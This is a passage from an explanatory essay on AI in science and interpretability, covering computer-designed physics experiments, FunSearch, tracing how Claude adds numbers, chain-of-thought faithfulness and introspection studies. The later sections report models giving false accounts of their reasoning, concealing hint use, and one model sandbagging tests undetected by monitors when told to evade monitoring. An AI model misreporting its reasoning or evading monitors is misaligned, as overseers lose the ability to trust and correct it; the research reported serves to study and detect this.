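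If the finding holds up, doctors could use it without Pleiades. Laboratories can measure fragment length directly, so doctors wouldn't need the kind of training people needed to see the differences between men's and women's retinas. When Goodfire published the result, it was still checking it in larger groups, and nobody had shown by experiment why Alzheimer's would change the fragments. Differences in how clinics collected the blood might also affect fragment length. If those differences explain the result, the autoencoder would have correctly identified what the classifier used, but doctors would have learned only about the blood samples, not the disease.

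## Physics experiments designed by computer, and programs offered as answers

AlphaFold's answers depend on weights that nobody can read, but programs with no neural network have produced equally puzzling answers in experimental physics. The physicist Mario Krenn writes programs that design experiments. A physicist can read every line of such a program and identify every mirror and crystal in a design, but may still not know why the arrangement works. Krenn's group has sometimes found the reason and reused it in many other experiments, but has had less success with its largest designs.

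### Searching through optical parts

In late 2013 Krenn and colleagues in Vienna wanted to produce three photons (particles of light) that would all give the same random number, 0, 1 or 2, when measured. Physicists call particles that share a quantum state in this way entangled, and they call this state a three-dimensional GHZ state. The group spent weeks at blackboards, and every arrangement of equipment they tried failed.

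Krenn then wrote Melvin, the program that *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (2015) introduced. As Krenn, Erhard and Zeilinger (2020), in *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments*, describe it, Melvin repeats four steps:

1. Place two crystals that emit pairs of photons on a virtual table, and add parts at random from a toolbox of beam splitters, holograms, prisms and so on.
2. Discard the set-up if it fails a quick test, for example if the photons from the two crystals never mix.
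3. Calculate the quantum state of the photons that come out.
4. Compare this state with the target. If it matches, report the set-up and, if useful, add it to the toolbox as a new part.

With 120 choices for each of 15 parts, there are about 10³¹ possible set-ups, so Melvin can try only a tiny fraction of them. It still found a way to make the GHZ state in about five hours of processor time. Experimenters produced the state in a laboratory more than three years later.

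### The design that looked like a bug

Krenn next gave Melvin two crystals that each emitted a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions. Combining the pairs should have given at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. After about 50,000 hours of processor time, Melvin had found 21 kinds of entanglement. Twenty were within the limit, but one had ten dimensions.

Krenn first thought "My program has a bug", according to Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived*. He was still studying the printouts in early 2016, and eventually saw that Melvin had put the crystals inside an interferometer, a device that splits a path of light and joins it again. This made the two crystals equivalent to a larger number of crystals with overlapping paths. Three physicists at the University of Rochester had used overlapping paths in a simpler experiment in 1991, but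 Krenn's group had not known of the technique, and it was not in Melvin's toolbox.

In October 2016, Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues published the general principle in *Entanglement by Path Identity*. Their first example has four crystals and four paths, and each path ends at a detector. Two of the crystals emit horizontally polarised photons (H) and the other two emit vertically polarised ones (V).

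| Crystal | Polarisation | Paths its two photons take |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | a and c |
| 2 | H | b and d |
| 3 | V | c and d |
| 4 | V | a and b |

Suppose the crystals emit exactly two photon pairs, and the experimenters keep only the cases where all four detectors click. If crystals 1 and 3 fire, two photons take path c and none takes b, so one detector stays silent. Only two combinations put one photon in every path: crystals 1 and 2, which give four H photons, and crystals 3 and 4, which give four V photons. Nothing in the experiment records which of these happened, so under quantum mechanics the two possibilities combine into one entangled state, even though no crystal emitted an entangled pair.

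People can reuse this explanation. A physicist can check a new arrangement by working out which crystals could fill every path, without running a simulation. Krenn and colleagues used the principle to design experiments with more photons and more dimensions, including one with six photons entangled in five dimensions. A team led by Lan-Tian Feng in China later worked with Krenn to build a related four-crystal experiment on a chip.

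The principle also led to a better way of writing designs down. If each path is drawn as a dot and each crystal as a line joining two dots, the question becomes which sets of lines touch every dot exactly once. Krenn's next program, Theseus, uses these diagrams and removes every line the design doesn't need. Scientific American reports that the group needed days or weeks to understand one of Melvin's designs, but could understand those from Theseus almost immediately.

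Designs in this form can still surprise people. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* describes how Sören Arlt, one of Krenn's students, used a later program to look for a way to entangle photons that had never interacted. The program's design was simpler than the standard one from 1993 and looked nothing like it. Krenn was convinced it was wrong, but a separate mathematical analysis confirmed that it worked, and a team in Nanjing built it in 2024.

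### Detectors for gravitational waves

Krenn then applied the approach to a much larger instrument. LIGO detects gravitational waves, ripples in space and time, by sending laser light along two four-kilometre arms. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023; published in *Physical Review X* in 2025) describes a search for better detector layouts.

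Their program, Urania, starts from a grid of beam splitters surrounded by mirrors. A mirror that lets all light through has no effect, so Urania can add or remove parts by gradually changing how much light they reflect. Choosing a layout therefore means adjusting numbers, 187 of them for a three-by-three grid. A simulator scores each design by its sensitivity at 100 frequencies, with penalties for light strong enough to damage the equipment. When the researchers used fewer, the search produced useless designs, sensitive only at the exact frequencies tested. Urania runs 1,000 searches at once, each of which changes the numbers in whatever direction improves the score, and a separate process removes parts that make no difference. The project took about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

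The researchers compared Urania's designs with Voyager, a planned successor to the current LIGO detectors. They first tuned more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each task, so that Urania's designs could not outperform it merely by having better settings for the same layout.

| Target | Designs that beat the tuned Voyager | Largest gain in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| General use | 7 | 4.2 times |
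| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10 | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 3 | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron star mergers | 39 | 5.3 times |

These add up to 59 designs, although the text of the 2023 paper gives the total as 50. On average, the best design for supernovae was 1.6 times as sensitive, and the best for neutron star mergers was 4.1 times as sensitive. The latter would let the detector observe a volume of space about 4.1³ = 69 times as large. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, a page by Adhikari's group, now gives the increase in volume as about 50 times.

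All these gains come from simulations, and the main comparison left out noise from the heat of the mirrors. When the researchers calculated this noise for their simplified designs, it was unacceptably high in those with very short cavities, so they had to revise those designs.

### How much of the detectors people understood

The 2023 paper explains three designs. Most of the designs examined feed light into the arms from two lasers, whereas LIGO splits the light of one. In the supernova design, light pushes on mirrors weighing only ten grams. This extends a known effect called an optical spring, and it amplifies the signal about a thousandfold but the quantum noise much less. Quanta Magazine reports that one design, which had an extra three-kilometre ring for the light, took months to understand. Adhikari's team concluded that it probably relied on a way of reducing noise that Russian physicists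 had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried.

To explain the design for neutron star mergers, the researchers had to simplify it, which halved its sensitivity. If the loss were even across all frequencies, the gain in volume would fall from about 69 times to about nine. They therefore explained a weaker version of the design Urania had found. The beginner's method for the Rubik's Cube is similarly easier to learn but takes more moves.

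Krenn has since described the result less favourably. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) write that after half a year of analysis the group could not grasp the "underlying big picture" of the detector designs. The group could calculate that the designs worked but "failed to understand why". This seems to conflict with the three explanations in the earlier paper. Perhaps the researchers could say what each main part did, but could not say why those parts belonged together or predict what another good design would look like, although they could do both with the four crystals.

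Krenn and Champion argue that any design that beats the best human ones must contain ideas people can learn from. That is likely, but better performance doesn't guarantee it. Voyager was tuned before the comparison, which showed that Urania's layouts were better, but a layout could be better because of dozens of small effects that add up. The longest wins in chess endgame tables are better than any human play, yet grandmasters have found little to learn from them.

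### Three ways a machine can help people understand

For *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), Krenn, Pollice and colleagues asked dozens of scientists how computers had helped them understand something new. The paper takes its definition of understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who hold that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory of it and can recognise the theory's typical consequences without an exact calculation. A physicist who can see that crystals 1 and 3 will leave a detector with no signal meets this standard.

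The researchers distinguish three roles for the machine:

- **A microscope** shows people something they can't observe directly. For example, a simulation of the coronavirus spike protein revealed new functions of the sugars attached to it.
- **A source of inspiration** produces a surprising answer, which people then explain and generalise. Melvin's ten-dimensional design is an example.
- **An agent of understanding** generalises the idea itself and applies it to new problems. The researchers found no example of this in 2022.

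They also proposed a test for the third role. A machine teaches a theory to a human student, and a human referee then questions the machine and the student separately. If the referee can't tell their explanations apart in quality over a range of non-trivial problems, the machine understands the theory.

Like Michie's highest grade, this test depends on what a person gains from the machine. But Michie compared people who had received the lesson with people who had only the data, while Krenn and colleagues compare the student with the teacher. A machine with a shallow grasp of a theory could pass if its student soon reached the same level and the referee asked easy questions, and one that understood the theory deeply could fail because its student was slow. Any referee would also find it hard to judge explanations of a theory that is new to everyone. Krenn and Champion add that the test can't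 be used on a large scale.

*Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research* (2023) points out that it is unclear whether a machine must understand something to help people understand it. The example of Melvin suggests that it need not, since the program combined parts at random and checked the results, and the physicists supplied all of the understanding.

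In 2022 Krenn and colleagues believed that a machine with real understanding should always be able to pass it on to people. Krenn and Champion are less sure, because a system with more memory and speed might use models too complicated for any person to understand. They want researchers to build a "Teacher AI" that would draw diagrams, set exercises and answer questions about other machines' discoveries, but they had seen no practical work on one when they wrote.

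### Asking for a program instead of a design

Another remedy is to change the form of the answer. A drawing of a heptagon shows one shape, but a short program can draw a regular polygon with any number of sides N:

```
repeat N times:
    draw a line
    turn left by 360/N degrees
```

Anyone who reads it can see what all the shapes have in common. The four-crystal experiment also belongs to a family. Its crystals join the paths in a ring, a–c–d–b and back to a, with H and V alternating. The following program extends it to any even number of photons N:

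```
for i from 1 to N:
    put a crystal between path i and the next path round the ring
    if i is odd, make its photons H; otherwise make them V
```

It works because an even ring can be split into neighbouring pairs in exactly two ways, one all H and the other all V. This reason doesn't appear in the program, but the program makes the pattern easy to see.

Arlt, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models*, trained a neural network to write programs of this kind, an approach they call meta-design. Running a program to see which quantum states it produces is much easier than finding a program that produces a given family of states. The researchers therefore generated random programs, ran each one for the three smallest sizes, and trained the network on 56 million examples to predict each program from its three states.

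They then gave the network the first three states from each of 20 families that interest physicists, and let it write between 800 and 2,500 programs for each.

| Result of the best program | Families |
|---|---|
| Correct for the first three sizes and the larger ones tested | 6 |
| Correct for the first three sizes, then wrong | 6 |
| Wrong within the first three sizes | 8 |

Physicists already had general constructions for four of the six successes, but the other two were new. One of the new ones produces states in which certain results never occur in neighbouring photons, a pattern known from experiments with atoms. Nobody had known how to build the whole family of states with light. Arlt and colleagues report that the crystals repeat in recognisable blocks, which come from the loop in the program.

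The tests covered only two sizes beyond the three supplied, so they don't show on their own that a program is right for every size. Readable code lets a person look for a proof that the pattern continues.

The six partial failures show a limit of learning from examples. The first three states in the neighbouring-photon family have 5, 8 and 13 terms. The next number could be 21, if each number is the sum of the previous two, or 20, if the gaps grow by two each time. Both rules fit the examples, but only the first is right for this family. A program can therefore be short, readable and correct for every example given, yet not express the intended rule.

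### FunSearch and the cap set problem

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind (2023) announced as a way to make discoveries with language models, applies a similar idea to mathematics. Its best-known result concerns strings of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different strings form a line if, in every position, their digits are either all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of strings that contains no line, and mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be.

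One simple rule is to keep every string that has no 2 in it. Three digits can't all be different if they are only 0s and 1s, so the three strings would have to be identical. The rule therefore works for any n, but it doesn't give the largest sets.

| Digits in each string | Possible strings | Strings kept by the "no 2s" rule | Best known before FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 27 | 8 | 9 |
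| 4 | 81 | 16 | 20 |
| 8 | 6,561 | 256 | 496 |

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues wrote most of the program themselves. The program goes through the strings in order of priority and keeps each one unless it would complete a line. The language model wrote only the function that sets the priority. A computer ran each version and scored it by the number of strings it kept, so a mistake by the model led only to a low score. The computer then showed the best versions to the model as a basis for new ones.

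For eight digits, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 strings. The priority function was short enough to study, whereas a bare list of the strings would have been hard to learn from. The function repeatedly checks whether digits in mirrored positions match, such as the second and the last, and changes the string's score if they do. This helped the researchers construct the set directly by hand.

The researchers learned something more useful from a related problem with strings of 12 digits. They noticed that the solution treated the digits as four groups of three, and that rotating the digits within any group left the whole set unchanged. They then told FunSearch to look only for solutions with this symmetry, which left far fewer possibilities. For long strings, this raised the guaranteed minimum growth of the largest cap set from a factor of about 2.218 to 2.2202 for each extra digit.

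### Readable code without a reason

The same priority function also shows this remedy's limits. It multiplies scores by numbers such as 1.5 and 0.5, which the code doesn't explain. Any numbers that put the strings in the same order would give the same set, so some of these values may not matter, but a reader has to experiment to find out which ones do. The record is also only for strings of eight digits, so the function doesn't provide a rule for finding the largest cap set at every length.

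Longer programs make the problem worse. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025 as a successor to FunSearch, can rewrite whole files of hundreds of lines instead of one short function. The code it writes may also search for the answer rather than describe it. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the long-standing method. It improved a program that adjusted a large table of numbers until they gave a correct method. A person who understands that program knows how the computer found the table, but not why 48 multiplications are enough.

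Even a short program that covers every case may not help. The five steps that fill in a chess endgame table are easy to read and give the right result for every position, but they don't teach anyone to win with a queen against a rook. The crystal program is more useful because a person can follow its consequences without a computer. Arlt and colleagues say that readable code makes the underlying principles easy to find, and their two new families support this. But they did not compare physicists who read the programs with physicists who saw only the individual designs, so they have not measured how much the code itself helps.

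## A language model asked how it added two numbers

Unlike FunSearch, which produced code without reasons, language models give reasons when asked. It is hard to tell whether these are the real ones, because usually nobody knows how the model reached its answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a case simple enough to check. They traced how a model added 36 and 59, then asked it how it had done so.

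### Two paths to 95

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given "36+59=", Claude worked along two paths at once. One path estimated the size of the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gave a total near 92. The other path worked out only the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

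Together, the estimate and the last digit are enough to find the sum, and neither path carries a 1. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the candidates near 92 are 85 and 95, and 95 is closer. The estimate can be off by up to 4 in either direction and still lead to the right answer when combined with the last digit.

The researchers asked Claude for the sum in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, Claude replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. The researchers had also traced the 95 in this conversation and found the same two paths, so the reply did not accurately describe how Claude got the answer.

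### How the researchers traced the paths

The units inside Claude are hard to read because each one takes part in many unrelated jobs. The researchers got round this in four steps:

1. They trained a second network to imitate Claude's units using 30 million features. As with the sparse autoencoder for Evo 2, only a few features are active at a time, and many of them match ideas that people can name.
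2. To label the features for addition, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when each feature was active. One was active when the first number ended in 6 and the second in 9, or the other way round.
3. For 36 + 59, they calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the others and the final answer. They removed the weak links and grouped similar features by hand, which left a diagram of the main paths.
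4. They went back to Claude itself, suppressed one group of features at a time, and checked whether the answer changed as the diagram predicted.

The diagram describes the imitation, so the suppression tests matter as a check on Claude itself. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", Claude answered 98. The tens digit stayed 9, and the last digit became 8, as it would for 9 + 9. When they suppressed "ends in 9", Claude answered 91, which is close to but not the 92 expected from 6 + 6 in the last digit.

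The 6-and-9 feature is also active when Claude predicts the year a journal volume appeared in a list of references. For volume 36 of *Polymer*, the calculation is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the 6-and-9 feature with one for 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead.

A little algebra shows why the network needs features for particular pairs of digits. Suppose that a single feature tried to detect every pair that adds up to 5. Like the units in the XOR network, it adds a contribution p from the first digit to a contribution q from the second, and turns on if the total is positive. It must turn on for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3:

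p(1) + q(4) > 0 and p(2) + q(3) > 0

Adding these and regrouping gives:

[p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)] > 0

At least one of the brackets must be positive, so the feature also wrongly turns on for 1 + 3 or for 2 + 4. As with XOR, the solution is to add a layer of units between the inputs and the feature. In Claude, these units act as a memorised table of one-digit sums.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The imitation doesn't reproduce Claude exactly, so each diagram includes corrections that nobody can interpret. It also copies Claude's choices about which earlier words to use at each point, without explaining them. Changing the two paths changed the answer, which is strong evidence that they help to produce it. Because of the method's gaps, there is weaker evidence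 that Claude does nothing like carrying anywhere else.

Researchers have found that other models also add in ways that schools don't teach. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* reports that Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Subhash Kantamneni describes models that represent numbers along a spiral and add them rather like angles on a clock face.

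### Why the account differs from the calculation

Claude learned to add and to describe adding from different examples. Training on completed sums made it more likely to produce the right digits, through whatever changes to the weights had that effect, while training on people's explanations of sums made it more likely to write about carrying. Training never compared those explanations with how Claude itself calculated, so it didn't reward Claude for making the two match.

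The two abilities can also develop at different times. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained models to have new preferences and asked them about those preferences in separate conversations. During training, the models acquired the preferences long before they began to describe them faithfully.

Claude's textbook account correctly explains why 36 and 59 make 95, but like the copying pupil's recital of the rule for carrying, it doesn't describe how the answer was reached. It is probably also a better lesson than an accurate description would be. Carrying works for numbers of any length and requires only one-digit sums, while Claude's estimate of the answer's size depends on many overlapping features that nobody could memorise. But the lesson contains nothing new, because Claude learned it from people.

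### Reasoning written before the answer

Claude explained its sum only after giving the answer, so the explanation can't have helped to produce it. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this reasoning a chain of thought. Each new word depends on the words before it, so if the model writes down that it is carrying a 1, it can use that 1 to work out the answer. A chain of thought could therefore be faithful, meaning that it shows steps the model actually used.

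Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude's written steps matched the diagram of its computation in some cases but not in others. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the diagram showed Claude working out the square root of 64, as it had written. When a problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Claude could not calculate directly, it wrote that it was using a calculator. It had no calculator, and the diagram showed no sign of a real calculation.

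In a third example, Claude had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, but the user said they had already got 4. Claude worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 and writing down 0.8 as the cosine so that the next step would lead to 4. When the researchers changed the user's answer, Claude's reasoning consistently led to the new one. In the square root problem, a wrong suggestion from the user didn't change the result.

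### How often models mention a hint

Tracing is too slow for thousands of answers, so most studies introduce a known influence on the answer and check whether the written reasoning mentions it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early test by Turpin and colleagues (2023), who showed models multiple-choice examples in which the first option was always correct. The models followed this pattern in their own answers but generally gave other reasons for them.

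Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to models that write out long reasoning. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions, such as an answer that the user favoured or one contained in the question's metadata. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 per cent of the time.

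The unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than the faithful reasoning, so a longer explanation is not necessarily more faithful. Chen and colleagues also studied models whose training rewarded them for using hints. These models used the hints more, but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of the six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. Hints changed 10,276 of them.

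| Model | Study | Reasoning that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chen and colleagues | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chen and colleagues | 39% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of 12) | Young | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of 12) | Young | 89.9% |

The type of training predicted a model's score better than its size did. The score also depends on who decides what counts as a mention. Three ways of judging the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, which is a large uncertainty but much smaller than the 50-point gap between the best and worst models.

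In a keyword count, acknowledgements of the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. But a final answer is usually a summary, so the hint could also have been left out along with other details. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer learns much less about what caused it.

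These percentages measure only whether a model discloses one known cause, so reasoning that mentions the hint could still be wrong about everything else. Reasoning can also be unfaithful when no hint is planted, and *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests for this by looking for contradictions. If a model answers yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped, at least one of its arguments was probably a justification for an answer the model already favoured. Models trained to reason at length did better on such tests but were not entirely faithful.

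It is unclear whether rewarding correct answers makes a model's stated reasoning more faithful. Chen and colleagues found that faithfulness improved modestly but soon levelled off. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a later experiment in which faithfulness fell by 10 to 14 points while accuracy stayed the same. Rewarding the right answer does not directly train a model to describe how it got there.

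### Explanations that help to predict a model

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation helps someone predict what it will do next. They asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and had them explain their answers. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar question, with and without seeing the explanation.

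The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, for example, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30 per cent. Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11 to 36.5 per cent. The set included then-recent models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families.

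About 6 to 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

This experiment detected a false explanation because the model's next answer contradicted it. The same test would not detect the error in Claude's account of its sum, because someone who believed that Claude carried the 1 would still predict its answers correctly. Even a wrong answer might not reveal the error. If Claude's estimate were ten too low, the two paths would produce 85, the same answer a pupil would get by forgetting to carry. An explanation can therefore help people predict a model's answers without describing its computation.

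*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question again, so a single run is weak evidence about whether its explanations are faithful.

### The newest models

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reviewed what the leading companies had published up to October 2026. They distinguish three ways in which written reasoning can be unfaithful, and each needs its own test:

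- The model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification. Planted hints can reveal this.
- The model may need to write something in order to have more steps of computation, while the words themselves don't describe what it computes. Researchers can test this by changing or deleting steps and seeing whether the answer changes.
- The model may hide information in its choice of words. If rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning makes the answers worse, the exact wording was doing some of the work.

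No leading company reports a full set of these tests. Anthropic's internal scores show some unfaithful reasoning in all its recent models, though less in the more powerful ones. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, suggest that in some situations the model's reasoning is less faithful than an earlier model's. The companies use different tests, so their results can't be compared with each other or with Chen and colleagues' percentages.

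OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing. OpenAI found no evidence of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. These results mostly concern what Astra can do when instructed, not how often it misreports its reasons in normal use.

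Astra can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. This makes its written reasoning a less reliable record of how it solved a problem, because it may not have needed the steps it wrote.

### What models can report about their own insides

A model that misdescribes its arithmetic might still be accurate about other aspects of itself. Binder and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict its own behaviour in imaginary situations. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the results suggest that the model had information about itself that its past behaviour alone did not reveal. Mayne and colleagues similarly found that a model's own explanations were better for predicting its behaviour than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger.

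Neither result shows that a model can observe its own workings. To predict its answer to an imaginary question, a model may only need to start answering it. Claude could predict that it would say 95 in this way and still be wrong about how it got there.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey, the addition study's lead author, looked for more direct evidence by planting a concept for the model to detect. In this method, which *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) also describes, the researcher takes a pattern of activations that represents a concept, adds it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asks whether the model notices anything unusual. Because the researcher chose the concept, the model's answer can be checked. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sometimes detected the change and named the concept. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 did so about 20 per cent of the time.

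*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets out the four conditions that Lindsey requires of an introspective report. The report must be accurate, and it must change if the internal state changes. The model must not have worked out the state by reading its own earlier output. It must also represent the fact that it is in that state, instead of just turning the state into words. Claude's account of how it added the numbers fails the first condition. The last is the hardest to test, because a model with activations for "bread" might produce the word "bread" without representing anything about itself.

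Researchers disagreed in their 2026 replies about how much these tests prove. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that models could not reliably distinguish changes to their activations from changes to their input text, so the models may only have detected that something was odd. In another kind of test, models had to predict labels based on their own activations, but simple classifiers that saw only the input text did equally well.

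Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked eight models with public weights whether someone had altered their computation, and none did better than chance, even though the information was present inside them. One model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but its confidence distinguished real alterations from sham ones with an AUC of 0.647. By contrast, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* reports that models with as few as two or three billion weights can detect injected concepts, while those with one billion can't. The two studies used different tests, which may explain the disagreement.

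If models misreport their computations because training never rewarded accurate reports, one remedy is to reward accuracy. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used existing interpretability methods to work out what a model's features represented, how its activations affected one another, and which input words had influenced its output. They then trained models on tens of thousands of these findings, written as sentences. The trained models could describe some new cases correctly. A model generally learned to explain itself better than a different model, even a much more capable one, could learn to explain it.

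This approach could reduce the failures that Chen and colleagues measured, since a model that accurately reported which words influenced its answer would have to mention the hint. But the answer key comes from interpretability methods that make mistakes. A model could learn to repeat those mistakes and still score well.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no answer key. Two language models are trained together. The first turns a list of activations into a description in ordinary language, and the second rebuilds the activations from that description alone. For example, if the activations represent a plan to end a line of poetry with "rabbit" but the description is only "this is a poem", the second model will rebuild them badly. Training therefore pushes the first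 model to include the plan in its description.

A good reconstruction shows that the description carries information about the activations, but some of its statements may still be false. For example, the two models might come to give some words meanings that the second model decodes correctly but a person would misread. A better check uses a model that researchers deliberately gave a flaw. A LessWrong post with the same title reports that AI agents investigating such a model did better with these descriptions than with other methods. The agents could sometimes find the flaw without seeing the data that had caused it. This shows that the descriptions can help an investigator, but not that every sentence in them is right.

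### People who misreport their own reasons

People also give confident, false accounts of why they did something. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

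In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon". Later they had to name things, such as a detergent. The word pairs raised the frequency of related answers, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 per cent on average. Students rarely mentioned the pairs when asked to explain these answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

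Nisbett and Wilson propose that people answer such questions by judging what would be a plausible cause, not by remembering what happened in their minds. This would explain why people who had only read a description of an experiment guessed much the same causes as the participants reported. On this view, people are right about their reasons when the real cause is obvious.

Claude's account of its sum fits this pattern. Carrying is the obvious way to get 95, so someone who knew nothing about Claude would have guessed it. The models Turpin and colleagues tested made the same kind of mistake as the shoppers: they chose answers by position but gave other reasons.

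Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence about people. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Other psychologists later criticised the statistics in several of the studies, and reanalysed one to show that people did have some access to their reasons.

The comparison with models is imperfect. A person who learned carrying at school and works through the steps is probably using the method they describe, while Claude gives the same description without using the method. But Nisbett and Wilson's participants explained themselves no better than outsiders could, whereas Mayne and colleagues' models did better than outsiders. Although the tests were very different, this is some evidence that models' explanations contain more than a plausible guess.

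Researchers can also check models more precisely than people, because they can ask a model the same question with and without a hint and see which answers change. A student could name a detergent for the first time only once, so Nisbett and Wilson had to compare groups to estimate how many students the word pairs had influenced. For one target word, the number of students who reported an influence was 244 per cent of the number apparently influenced.

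Nisbett and Wilson did not test whether coaching would make people's reports more accurate. Li and colleagues have begun to test this with models, whose reports researchers can check against their activations.

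## AI mathematics in 2026: the Jacobian counterexample and the Riemann hypothesis

A language model's account of its own reasoning can be false even when its answer is right. In mathematics, an answer can be certain without an explanation, because people or computers can check every step. In July 2026 an AI model helped disprove the Jacobian conjecture with a formula that came without an explanation, and mathematicians explained most of it within a day. In November a mathematician working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of computer code, and nobody could yet explain the whole proof.

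### A formula that anyone can check

A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant at a point measures how much it stretches or shrinks volumes nearby. If the determinant isn't zero, the map sends different nearby points to different places, so it can be reversed locally. The Jacobian conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the original everywhere. With one variable this is easy to see, since only a straight line has a constant slope, and a sloping line never takes the same value twice.

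Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 July that the conjecture fails for three variables. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title from his post on X. According to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Akhil Mathew had prompted the question, and Anthropic's model Fable did work that led to the answer. With p as shorthand for 1 + xy, the map turns (x, y, z) into these three numbers:

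p³z + y²p(4 + 3xy)

y + 3xp²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, which a computer can confirm quickly. But the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone can check this by hand. For the second point, xy = −3/2 and p = −1/2, so the first coordinate of the output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

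The formula doesn't show why it works. A determinant like this could contain 1,330 terms, and all but one have to cancel. Each of the three expressions has at most 120 coefficients to adjust, so there are at most 360 in total. The mathematician Terence Tao concluded that a brute-force search was unlikely to find such a formula.

### What Tao's digestion added

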